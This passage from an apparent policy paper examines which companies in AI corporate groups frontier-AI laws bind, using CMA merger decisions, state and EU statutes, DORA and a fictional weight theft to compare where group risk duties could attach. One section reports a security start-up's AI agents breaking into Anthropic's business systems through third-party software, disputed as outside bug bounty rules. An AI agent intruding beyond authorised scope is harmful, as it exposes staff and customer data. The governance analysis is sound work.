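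| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | Counted as a merger; cleared because it did not threaten competition enough |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside the merger rules, because Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later change to full control |

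The CMA's decision on Inflection is the most useful for judging ties formed without buying shares. Microsoft had hired most of the start-up's team, including two of its founders, and licensed its technology. The CMA treated this as the acquisition of a business. Another company could hire away a developer's safety staff in the same way, and a supervisor that tracks only shareholdings and voting rights would miss it.

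In the OpenAI case, the CMA took into account that OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for computing power. Its decisions on Anthropic are now partly out of date, because Google has invested far more in the company since 2024 and both Amazon and Google have signed much larger contracts with it.

Neither authority was assessing safety. The CMA could clear a partnership because it left customers with enough choice, even if the partnership gave another company a copy of the weights. Its decisions are therefore useful evidence about influence but provide little evidence about whether a dangerous model could leak.

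### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists the systems involved as sales, human resources and IT.

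Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary, Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

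Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards for security research. Each had a commercial interest in its version, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic filed publicly for its listing on the day Chowdhary's article appeared.

Anthropic says the separation between its business systems and its models held. If true, this is the most important fact about the incident. The kinds of data stolen could still help a real attacker. Someone who knows an employee's salary, manager and recent messages can convincingly impersonate a colleague, and might use that to approach the people with access to the model weights.

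The route in would also not appear in ownership records. A supplier of office software may have no shares in a developer, no seat on its board and no role in running its models. Anthropic could close the connection once it knew about it, but could not inspect the supplier's systems as it could a subsidiary's. Any other developers that use the same software may have the same weakness, and each would need to hear about it from Anthropic, Cathedral or the supplier.

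## Which company in an AI group do present rules bind?

Most laws on frontier AI bind one company in each group. California, New York and Illinois impose duties on the company that trained a model, and the EU imposes them on the company that puts the model on the market. A cloud host or sister company can hold the model's weights without having most of these duties. Under the state laws, affiliates matter mainly for calculating revenue.

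| Law | Parent | Subsidiary that only holds weights | Cloud host | Is corporate control defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Bound if it trained the model or initiated the training | Not bound | Not bound for a customer's model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Bound if it trained the model or initiated the training, alone or in concert with others | Not bound, but the developer must file again if the model's ownership changes | Probably not bound for a customer's model, though one penalty clause is loosely worded | No |
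| EU AI Act | Bound if it markets the model under its own name | Not bound | Not bound if it only hosts the model | The test does not use control |

### California binds the company that trained the model

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or started training one. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

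| Duty or penalty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when deploying a new model | Basic facts and intended uses | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
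| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The affiliate definition matters only for the revenue test. If a parent company has $100 billion in revenue, its small AI subsidiary counts as a large frontier developer, but the duties apply only to the subsidiary unless the parent also trained the model or initiated its training.

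The act does not explain what it means to initiate training. A parent company probably does not initiate training when its board approves a yearly research budget. But if the parent's executives choose the model's size and order the training run, a court could find that the parent initiated it. The parent and subsidiary would then both be frontier developers of the same model.

A subsidiary that only holds weights is in a clearer position, because it has trained nothing and the company that trained the model remains responsible for it. That company's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties", which should cover theft from the subsidiary. But if the parent orders the subsidiary to give the weights to another affiliate, the transfer is arguably authorised.

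A cloud host that rents out computers for training is not a frontier developer on an ordinary reading, since its customer does the training. Amazon and Google also train their own models, and could be frontier developers of those. The computing power behind a frontier model includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. If a host fine-tunes a customer's model, the act does not settle whether the customer's original run counts as the host's.

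The act does not require hosts to tell developers about a breach. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so it relies on its contract with the host to learn of one in time. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could have its weights stolen from a host and have no such incident to report.

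### Is a sister company a third party?

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a "third party" for use, modification or copying. Making it available mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A cloud company that resells the model is clearly a third party, but the act does not specify whether a sister company is one.

If a sister company counts as a third party, giving it the model is deployment, and the developer must publish a report. If it does not, a large developer would presumably treat the sister company's work as internal use and cover it in its confidential summaries to the state. A smaller frontier developer does not have to submit these summaries, so it could then share a model across its group without telling anyone.

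The act forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents and report serious dangers. If a group employs its safety team through a separate company, that company may not be a frontier developer, so the prohibition may not cover it. California's general whistleblower law would still apply. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

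### A $300 million developer with a large investor

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person who controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another, but it does not define corporate control. The NAIC model act has much the same definition of an affiliate and also defines control, which it presumes when a person holds at least 10 percent of the votes.

Suppose a frontier developer earns $300 million a year, and a company that earns $40 billion holds 30 percent of its votes.

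| Meaning of control | Is the investor an affiliate? | Revenue that counts | Is the developer large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes | No | $300 million | No |
| Power in fact to direct management and policies | Depends on the other shareholders, the board and any contracts | $300 million or $40.3 billion | Depends |
| Presumption at 10 percent, borrowed from insurance law | Yes, unless the investor rebuts it | $40.3 billion | Yes, unless the investor rebuts it |

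On the first reading, the developer needs no safety framework and faces no civil penalty under the act. On the third, it normally has all the duties of a large developer, even though its models and risks are the same.

The second reading seems the most likely. California's Corporations Code has a similar definition of affiliate and, for most purposes, defines control as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies. That definition does not automatically apply to SB 53, but a court would have good reason to look at it. The investor with 30 percent might win most votes and have control in fact if thousands of small shareholders held the rest, but probably not if a founder held 60 percent.

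Other parts of the act support different readings. Courts must construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and one section describes large frontier developers as "well-resourced", which may be true of a company with a rich investor. But the same section directs the state's Department of Technology to favour tests that companies can apply in advance and outsiders can verify when it recommends changes to the main definitions. A fixed percentage would meet those criteria better than an inquiry into influence.

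If the investor also owns all of a sister company that earns $250 million, that company is the developer's affiliate only if the investor controls the developer. In that case the investor's revenue already puts the developer far above $500 million, so the sister company's revenue makes no difference.

If the founder who holds 60 percent of the developer's votes also owns the sister company, the two companies are under common control on any plausible reading. Their combined revenue is $550 million, so the developer counts as large whatever the investor's position.

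Even this result depends on how sales between the companies are counted. Suppose $60 million of the sister's revenue comes from sales to the developer. Consolidated accounts would cancel those sales and show $490 million, just under the threshold. The act refers to the companies' gross revenues "collectively" but doesn't explain how to treat such sales.

These questions have little effect on the best-known developers. Anthropic, for example, counts as large on its own revenue, without adding any affiliate's. The meaning of control matters most for a young developer with modest revenue and a powerful backer.

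California has no quick way to settle this question. According to the committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but is not required to consider the definition of "affiliate".

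### New York and Illinois ask who owns the developer

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The first version covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing power for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new version uses California's $500 million revenue test. A lab with little revenue can therefore spend billions of dollars of investors' money without counting as a large developer, unless its affiliates have enough revenue.

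The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats the definitions of "affiliate" and "frontier developer" in California's SB 53 and also leaves "control" undefined. Unlike SB 53, it defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", so New York could more easily treat several companies that train a model together as one developer.

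Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act uses the same definitions of "affiliate" and "person" as New York's law.

Both states go further than California by requiring large developers, from January 2027, to file a statement about their ownership. If neither the developer nor its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, along with anyone who held that much in the past five years. If either company is publicly traded, the developer must list only owners of 50 percent or more.

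The higher threshold leaves out important investors. OpenAI would have to list Microsoft, but Anthropic need not name Amazon or Google now that its shares trade publicly. It would have had to name both if it had remained private. The acts also do not define an ownership "interest". Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of general votes through a company, which Anthropic would have to list if "interest" means votes, but not if it means economic value.

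A developer must file again when ownership of a frontier model changes. This would alert the state if a developer moved a model into a subsidiary that only holds weights. But giving a partner a copy of the weights might not require a new filing, because the partner can receive them under a licence without owning the model.

One penalty clause may apply to companies other than the developer. Both states ban large frontier developers from operating without a current statement. But the clause that sets a penalty of $1,000 a day refers to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term neither act defines. A cloud company that runs a developer's model arguably operates it. The better reading is that the penalty, like the ban, applies only to the developer, but a cautious cloud company would want confirmation.

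New York can clear up some of these doubts without a new law. The office that administers the RAISE Act is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. The office can write rules to implement the act and decide what the ownership statement must contain, so it could explain what counts as control or ask for a chart of the whole group.

In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, when the duty to publish a framework also begins. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The rule does not mention affiliates, so it might allow one parent company to own both, even though the parent would benefit from a favourable report. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including which employees and contractors are responsible for them. The audit could therefore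 cover a cloud host's work, but the developer can hand over only the records it has or can obtain by contract.

### The EU binds the company that markets the model

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act of 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. If a subsidiary trains a model and its parent sells it in Europe under the parent's brand, the parent is the provider. California's rules would bind the subsidiary and might not bind the parent at all.

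The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines apply this test to other arrangements. A developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository remains the provider. If several companies develop a model together, the provider is usually the one that coordinates the project. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few cloud partners would do that much training on a customer's model.

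A provider based outside the EU must generally appoint an authorised representative there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has prepared its technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the Commission's AI Office. It must give up the role, and tell the AI Office why, if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations. The representative can be a local subsidiary or an unrelated firm. Either way, regulators gain a contact in the EU, but the representative has no power over the provider's decisions.

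The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to assigning responsibility for the most serious risks at all levels of their organisation. This commitment could help a company whose safety, product and security teams report to different executives, but it does not make a cloud host or investor responsible for the signatory's model.

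The EU approach suits groups that sell through one well-known brand, but it is weaker for models that a group uses only internally. The act covers some of these models if the company uses them to provide services to others, but a model used only for the group's own research may legally have no provider. California's test applies once training begins, whether or not the developer ever sells the model.

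### The White House Accord names companies, not legal duties

In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord has four layers of controls, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* described it as "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

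The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. In September, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* named xAI instead of its parent, SpaceX.

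The difference may only be shorthand, but it affects what a board review would cover. A promise by SpaceX, unlike one by xAI alone, would bind the people who decide how much xAI can spend on safety.

Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, although both sell Anthropic's models to their cloud customers. An auditor hired by Anthropic could ask how the two companies protect Anthropic's model weights, but the accord gives Anthropic no new right to an answer. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine. If it does, it would have to decide which legal entity in each group is bound by them.

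### A framework covers what its developer chooses to include

The state laws leave much of this to the developers' own safety frameworks. A framework must cover ten topics, including cybersecurity, internal governance and the use of outside assessors. None of the ten topics requires the developer to list the subsidiaries, hosts and partners the framework applies to.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required Anthropic to document how models that needed its ASL-3 level of protection would meet that standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The policy was a commitment by Anthropic, so a cloud company hosting its models would owe Anthropic the necessary security only if their contract required it.

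Under SB 53, a large developer can owe a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, so a promise about subsidiaries or hosts has some legal force once the developer publishes it in the framework. This gives developers a reason to promise less and describe only their own systems, because a developer that guarantees its partners' security takes on the risk of their mistakes. Developers can also redact details to protect trade secrets or security, so the public may not learn which partners hold a model's weights.

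### The case for regulating developers instead of models

SB 53 uses a model's training to decide which developers it covers, then requires large developers to manage risks across their work. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should rely mainly on the developer's characteristics from the start.

They begin with the weaknesses of thresholds based on the computing power used in training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to reason before answering and performs better when it can use more computing power to answer, which these thresholds do not capture. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The computing power used in training is also hard to measure. Regulators would have to decide, for example, whether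 to count failed runs or the computing power used to generate training data.

Some risks do not come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a new training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or secretly abolish an internal safeguard. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example when a capable agent with little knowledge of biology is paired with a weaker model that has more. Rules that apply to individual models could miss all of these risks.

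Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine, because developers keep changing their models and must monitor them after release. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, so regulators also watch the bank.

As an illustration, they suggest covering any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one, though legislators could choose a different figure or measure. The main advantage is that a company's spending changes more slowly than its technology and is easier for non-specialists to follow. The two are less confident that this would work for dangerous models that are cheap to build. If many small companies could build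 systems that help make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover those companies.

The comparison with banking is persuasive for risks such as insider sabotage, which depend on how a company operates. It also brings a problem that bank supervisors know well, because a law that bases duties on a company's size has to define which entities count as part of the company.

### Could a developer split up to escape?

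A developer that spends $1.2 billion a year could divide its research between two companies that spend $600 million each. Under the sample wording, neither would meet the $1 billion threshold, because the definition does not mention affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection and reply that the law already has ways to deal with such schemes:

- Veil piercing lets a court hold owners responsible for a company's debts, usually when they have abused its separate status.
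- Substantive consolidation lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- The integrated enterprise test lets labour law treat separate companies as one employer if they share management, operations and ownership.
- Common-control tests let bank regulators treat companies as connected because of who controls them.

They add that only a few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt to evade the rules would be easy to spot. This is a good answer to a crude split, such as a well-known laboratory becoming two companies with the same owners and offices a month before a law takes effect.

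Their first three examples are less useful for deciding in advance who must comply, because courts usually apply them after a debt has gone unpaid, a company has gone bankrupt or an employee has sued. A safety regulator needs to know this before a dangerous training run begins. Common-control tests can work in advance, and a legislature could add them to the sample wording by counting spending "together with affiliates", as SB 53 does for revenue. But the legislature would also have to define control, which none of the three states has done.

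SB 53 still leaves room for a group to split a model's training between companies, because it adds up affiliates' revenue but not their computing power. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and its sister company then improves the model with another 2 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, but neither company used that much itself. On a literal reading, the group could have a frontier model even though neither company counts as a frontier developer.

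California could argue that their parent initiated the whole training, or that the act's liberal construction rule defeats the scheme. New York and Illinois have a stronger argument because they can treat companies acting in concert as one person. Ball and Ramakrishnan also refer to "related entities acting in concert" in summarising their proposal.

Ordinary commercial partnerships are harder for regulators to reach than arrangements made in bad faith. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models because it helped pay for them, and Amazon runs Anthropic's models because it sells cloud services. Neither arrangement is meant to escape regulation, so doctrines against abuse offer little help. A law meant to cover such partners would have to name them or define which ties bring a company within its scope.

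## Where should a group-wide assessment duty for AI attach?

None of the AI laws described above makes anyone assess the risks of a frontier developer's whole group. A legislature that wanted such an assessment would first have to decide who owes it. There are at least five candidates:

- the company that trains the model;
- the ultimate controlling person;
- every company that holds the model's weights or can release the model;
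- the developer, which would also have to bind its partners by contract;
- the partner itself, as under EU and UK rules on critical technology suppliers to finance.

Published proposals appear under their authors' names. The fictional group used to compare them, the comparison and the sample report are the author's own illustrations.

### A fictional group and a theft

Larch Holdings is a listed US company with no controlling shareholder. It has 72 percent of the votes in Larch AI, a developer in California. Harrow Cloud, a US company that rents computers to the group and sells access to its models, has the other 28 percent and names one of Larch AI's seven directors. Larch AI owns Larch Ireland, which sells the models in Europe. Larch Holdings also owns all of Larch Research, a laboratory outside the United States and the EU that tests models for the whole group.

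Larch AI has trained two models. Model A is on sale. Model B is unreleased and much better at breaking into computer systems.

| Model | Who holds a copy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Larch AI | Serving its own customers |
| A | Harrow Cloud | Serving cloud customers |
| B | Larch AI | Development |
| B | Larch Research, on computers rented from Harrow | Safety tests and programming |

Suppose an intruder steals a Harrow administrator's password and uses it to copy Model B from Larch Research's computers. Larch Research notices a large transfer but cannot tell who made it. Harrow can see from its logs which password the intruder used but does not know what the files contained. Larch AI knows how dangerous Model B is. Larch Holdings could close the laboratory but may be the last to hear about the theft. European customers will soon be calling Larch Ireland, which knows nothing about it.

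### The company that trains the model

Larch AI is the easiest company to regulate. California law already applies to it, and it knows the most about what its models can do. It also has revenue to pay a fine.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus the law on companies like this one, though they accept that it may sometimes need to target a closely related group of entities. They describe several possible requirements without endorsing any. Under one, a developer would disclose at regular intervals any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or deploying. It would also disclose major decisions made between those dates. Nobody would then have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, a constant difficulty for rules that require a report on each model.

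Such a disclosure would cover Model B where Larch AI holds it. Larch Research is harder to cover because it is a sister company, so Larch AI cannot order it to hand over records or improve its security.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a fault in one model can spread if the developer uses that model to build others or to monitor its own security. A fault could also spread between companies in a group. If Larch Research uses Model B to write the software that controls access to the group's computers, a hidden flaw could reach Larch Ireland and Larch Holdings, neither of which has trained a model. Larch AI could assess this risk only if the other companies told it what software they use.

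### The ultimate controlling person

US insurance law requires the ultimate controlling person to file Form F, and an AI law could likewise place the assessment duty on the ultimate controlling person. In the Larch group that is Larch Holdings, which can demand information from Larch Research, replace its directors and change its budget. If Larch AI wants to release Model B in August and Larch Research needs until October to test it, only Larch Holdings can overrule either of them. Placing the duty on Larch Holdings would make it accountable for the risks of that decision.

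But Larch Holdings depends on its subsidiaries for information and may employ few people who understand AI. A frontier developer can belong to a company with a very different main business, as xAI belongs to SpaceX. A legislature could let a subsidiary prepare the assessment while the parent stays liable for it. If the parent is foreign, though, a US state might be able to fine only Larch AI, which has no power over its parent.

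The parent's control also stops at Harrow. Harrow's 28 percent stake would count as control under the Federal Reserve's rules. Under the insurance model act, it would create a presumption of control, though Larch Holdings' majority would be good evidence against control. If an AI law borrowed either test, Harrow might have to assess a laboratory that it has no right to enter.

This is the main objection to including minority investors, and it is a good one for Harrow's role as a shareholder. A shareholder with one director out of seven cannot make Larch AI's managers answer its questions about Larch Research. But Harrow also runs computers that hold both models, and it knows more about the security of those computers than anyone at Larch Holdings. The law could require Harrow to report its votes, board seat and contractual rights as an investor, and the security of its computers as a host.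 A pension fund that held the same 28 percent but hosted no models would report only as an investor.

### Every company that holds weights or can release the model

A duty based on custody would cover Larch AI, Larch Research and Harrow, which can act fastest. Larch Research could disconnect its computers within minutes of noticing the transfer, while an instruction from the parent might take days.

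A legislature would need to define "release" carefully. Larch Ireland can open customer accounts for Model A but cannot publish the weights. Larch Holdings can order a release, although its own staff may have no technical access to either model. The legislature would have to decide whether the definition covers the authority to release a model, the technical ability to do so, or both.

The duty would also have to exclude models whose weights are public. Otherwise, if Larch AI published Model A's weights, everyone who downloaded them would hold a copy, and a rule meant for three companies would apply to thousands of people.

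Even with three companies, a wide boundary can make it unclear who is responsible for what. If each must assess the whole group, each may assume that another has done the difficult part, as BCCI's supervisors may have done. The law can reduce this danger by giving the companies different tasks. Each custodian would be responsible for its own copy, including who can reach it and how quickly the company can shut off access. One named company would be responsible for the overall assessment. An investigator could then establish after the theft whether Larch Research had concealed a weakness or Larch Holdings had never asked about it.

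One published proposal gives a lighter duty to a developer's commercial customers. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) revisits a plan she first made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would register their most advanced models with the national government before deploying them, and disclose each model's size, its training data, the tests they had run, and what they knew of its capabilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential and would not require the model to pass any test.

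Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered or face penalties, and would have to stop using it if the government suspended its registration. Harrow would therefore have a reason to make sure Larch AI had registered Model A. But the check would not cover how well Harrow protected its copy, and Model B might not be registered, because nobody has deployed it to customers. Hadfield leaves open whether companies should also have to check registration when they use a model only internally.

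### The developer, through contracts with its partners

A legislature could avoid regulating Harrow by making Larch AI responsible for the terms on which Harrow holds the weights. The law might require every hosting contract to include notice of a breach within 24 hours, access to security logs, a right to audit and a duty to delete the weights when the contract ends. Similarly, EU banks remain responsible for managing the risks of their technology suppliers, including through contractual protections, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

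Contracts can cover partners in any country and of any legal form. The developer can also adapt the terms to each partner. A host that stores a full copy of the weights needs stricter terms than a reseller that only passes on customers' questions.

How well this works depends on the developer's bargaining power. Harrow hosts Larch AI, gives it a sales channel and is its second-largest shareholder. If Harrow refuses an audit, Larch AI can accept the refusal or look for another host, which could take months. Anthropic, which also depends on its cloud partners for sales, would face a similar choice. A legal requirement would help the developer, because Harrow could not hold out for weaker terms if every frontier developer had to ask for the same ones.

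The legislature would also have to decide what counts as a violation. If Larch AI only has to sign a contract with the right clauses, it can comply even if Harrow ignores them. If Larch AI must pay for every mistake Harrow makes, it will demand compensation from Harrow in advance, which a small developer may not get. A middle course would be to penalise Larch AI if it failed to use its audit rights or act on the findings.

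Contracts are weakest between companies in the same group. Larch AI could sign the same terms with Larch Research, but both answer to Larch Holdings, which would probably never let one sue the other.

### The partner itself, as with critical suppliers to finance

Banks and insurers depend on a few cloud companies, so governments have already had to decide whether to regulate suppliers directly. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that this reliance could increase risks to financial stability unless authorities oversaw the suppliers' resilience more directly, according to HM Treasury (2024). The EU and the United Kingdom have since introduced such oversight.

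The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three European authorities, the EBA, EIOPA and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), designate critical suppliers of information and communication technology. The authorities first collected the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list on 18 November 2025. The 19 suppliers on it include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

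Under DORA, when a supplier belongs to a group, the authorities judge how critical it is by looking at the whole group's services, and the group must name one company as the authorities' point of contact, according to Advisera's *Article 31*. A bank or insurer may use a critical supplier based outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. The supplier must then report changes in how that subsidiary is managed, according to *Article 31, Designation Of Critical ICT Third-Party Service Providers*.

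The designation rules exempt technology companies that mainly serve their own financial group, wherever they are based. EBA (2024) confirmed this when a bank asked whether such a company outside the EU had to set up an EU subsidiary. The exemption is acceptable in finance because supervisors already watch the bank that uses the service. A similar exemption in an AI law would leave out Larch Research, which works only for its own group and holds the group's most dangerous model.

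The lead overseer, the European authority assigned to a critical supplier, can demand documents, summon the supplier's representatives and inspect its premises. The text of the law published by the Council of the European Union sets out what follows:

1. Within three months of finishing an investigation or inspection, the lead overseer makes recommendations.
2. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or to explain why it won't.
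3. If the supplier does not reply or gives a poor explanation, the lead overseer normally makes this public.
4. National supervisors tell banks and insurers about the risks, and the firms must take them into account.
5. As a last resort, national supervisors can order those firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

The lead overseer can impose periodic penalty payments on a supplier that withholds formally demanded information or resists an inspection. It cannot order the supplier to carry out a recommendation. The strongest pressure is the possible loss of customers, which affects a supplier that earns a lot from banks much more than one that could do without them.

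Inspections outside the EU are harder because they must relate directly to services for EU financial firms and require the supplier's consent and no objection from the local authority. If an inspection is impossible, the lead overseer works from the documents it has and explains the consequences. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

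The UK rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind a supplier only once the Treasury designates it, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains. The Treasury made its first four designations in July 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names one regional company from each of the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations Ltd. These companies' US parents make many of the decisions that affect security. According to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026), the four must follow resilience rules for the systemic services they provide to UK finance.

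Neither list yet includes a company whose main business is developing AI models, but European officials indicated at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that such companies would probably meet DORA's criteria in future. Business Quarter reports that some of these companies have expressed interest in joining the framework, though the officials gave no timetable. A supplier can also apply for designation, and the authorities must decide within six months. In the United Kingdom, the Treasury Committee had recommended designating AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). More designations will follow, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

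Designation under these rules would do little about the theft from Larch Research. The rules exist to keep services to banks and insurers running, and copying Model B does not interrupt those services. The lead overseer could ask how Harrow protects its administrators' passwords, because banks depend on the same passwords. But it would have no reason to ask what Model B can do, and it could not inspect the laboratory's computers if they served no EU financial firm.

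Legislators could still copy the method by requiring any company that hosts a frontier model's weights to open its records to an AI supervisor, whether or not it has financial customers. Harrow has the logs, can replace the stolen password and can afford penalties, so a direct duty would be more effective than a contract with Larch AI. But the developer would need to tell Harrow which files need the strongest protection.

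### Combining the five duties

| Who owes the duty | What it knows | What it can do | Can a US authority penalise it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch AI, as trainer | What both models can do | Protect its own copies; delay a release | Yes | The laboratory's records; Harrow's logs |
| Larch Holdings | What its subsidiaries report | Direct every company except Harrow | Yes | Harrow; anything the subsidiaries overlook |
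| Every custodian | The state of its own copy | Shut off its own copy | Larch AI and Harrow; Larch Research only with difficulty | Links between the copies |
| Larch AI, through contracts | What the contracts let it see | Sue the partner or leave it | Only Larch AI | Whatever the partner refuses to promise |
| Harrow, as partner | Its logs and staff | Replace the password; isolate its machines | Yes | What the models can do; the parent's plans |

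Only a combination of duties could have brought all the facts of the theft together. Larch Holdings would assess the whole group and answer for any omissions. Larch AI would supply the facts about its models and make sure its contracts let custodians share what they know. Each custodian, including Harrow, would tell a supervisor about its own copies and any incident involving them. If Larch Research withheld information, the authorities could penalise Larch Holdings, which had the power to make it disclose.

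This would give a supervisor considerable power, including over a company that trained neither model. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should give their staff broad discretion and information-gathering powers only where no other approach can achieve the goal, and concludes that this is the case for frontier developers. Applying these powers to Harrow would need a separate justification. There is a good reason to supervise its custody of the weights, since only Harrow has the logs, but that reason does not extend to the rest of its business.

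### A one-page group risk report

The author wrote the report below as an illustration, and no law requires such a report. Larch Holdings files this one confidentially after the quarter in which the theft took place.

| Subject | Larch Holdings, April to June 2027 |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | Larch AI, Larch Ireland and Larch Research. Harrow Cloud files its own statement on the weights it holds. |
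| Copies of weights | Model A: Larch AI (41 people can copy it) and Harrow (figure in Harrow's statement). Model B: Larch AI (12 people) and Larch Research (9 people, plus an unknown number of Harrow administrators). Larch Research received its copy on 4 April. |
| Internal use by affiliates | Since May, Larch Research has used Model B to write access-control software for the whole group. Nobody outside Larch Research reviewed this software. Larch AI will review all of it by 31 August. |
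| Safety work for the group | Larch Research's 30 testers do all our safety testing. Plans for July to September need 45: 20 for Model B, 15 for changes to Model A and 10 for the investigation below. We have moved Model B's release from August to October. |
| Ownership and control | On 2 May Harrow's share of Larch AI's votes rose from 24% to 28%. Harrow gained a board seat but no right to use Model B. |
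| Incidents | On 11 June an intruder used a stolen Harrow password to copy Model B from Larch Research. Larch Research noticed after 31 hours and told Larch AI two days later. Harrow has replaced the password. |
| What we do not know | Who has the weights; whether the intruder also copied Model A; how many Harrow administrators could reach Model B. |
| Person responsible | Chief risk officer, Larch Holdings. The board discussed this report on 20 July. |

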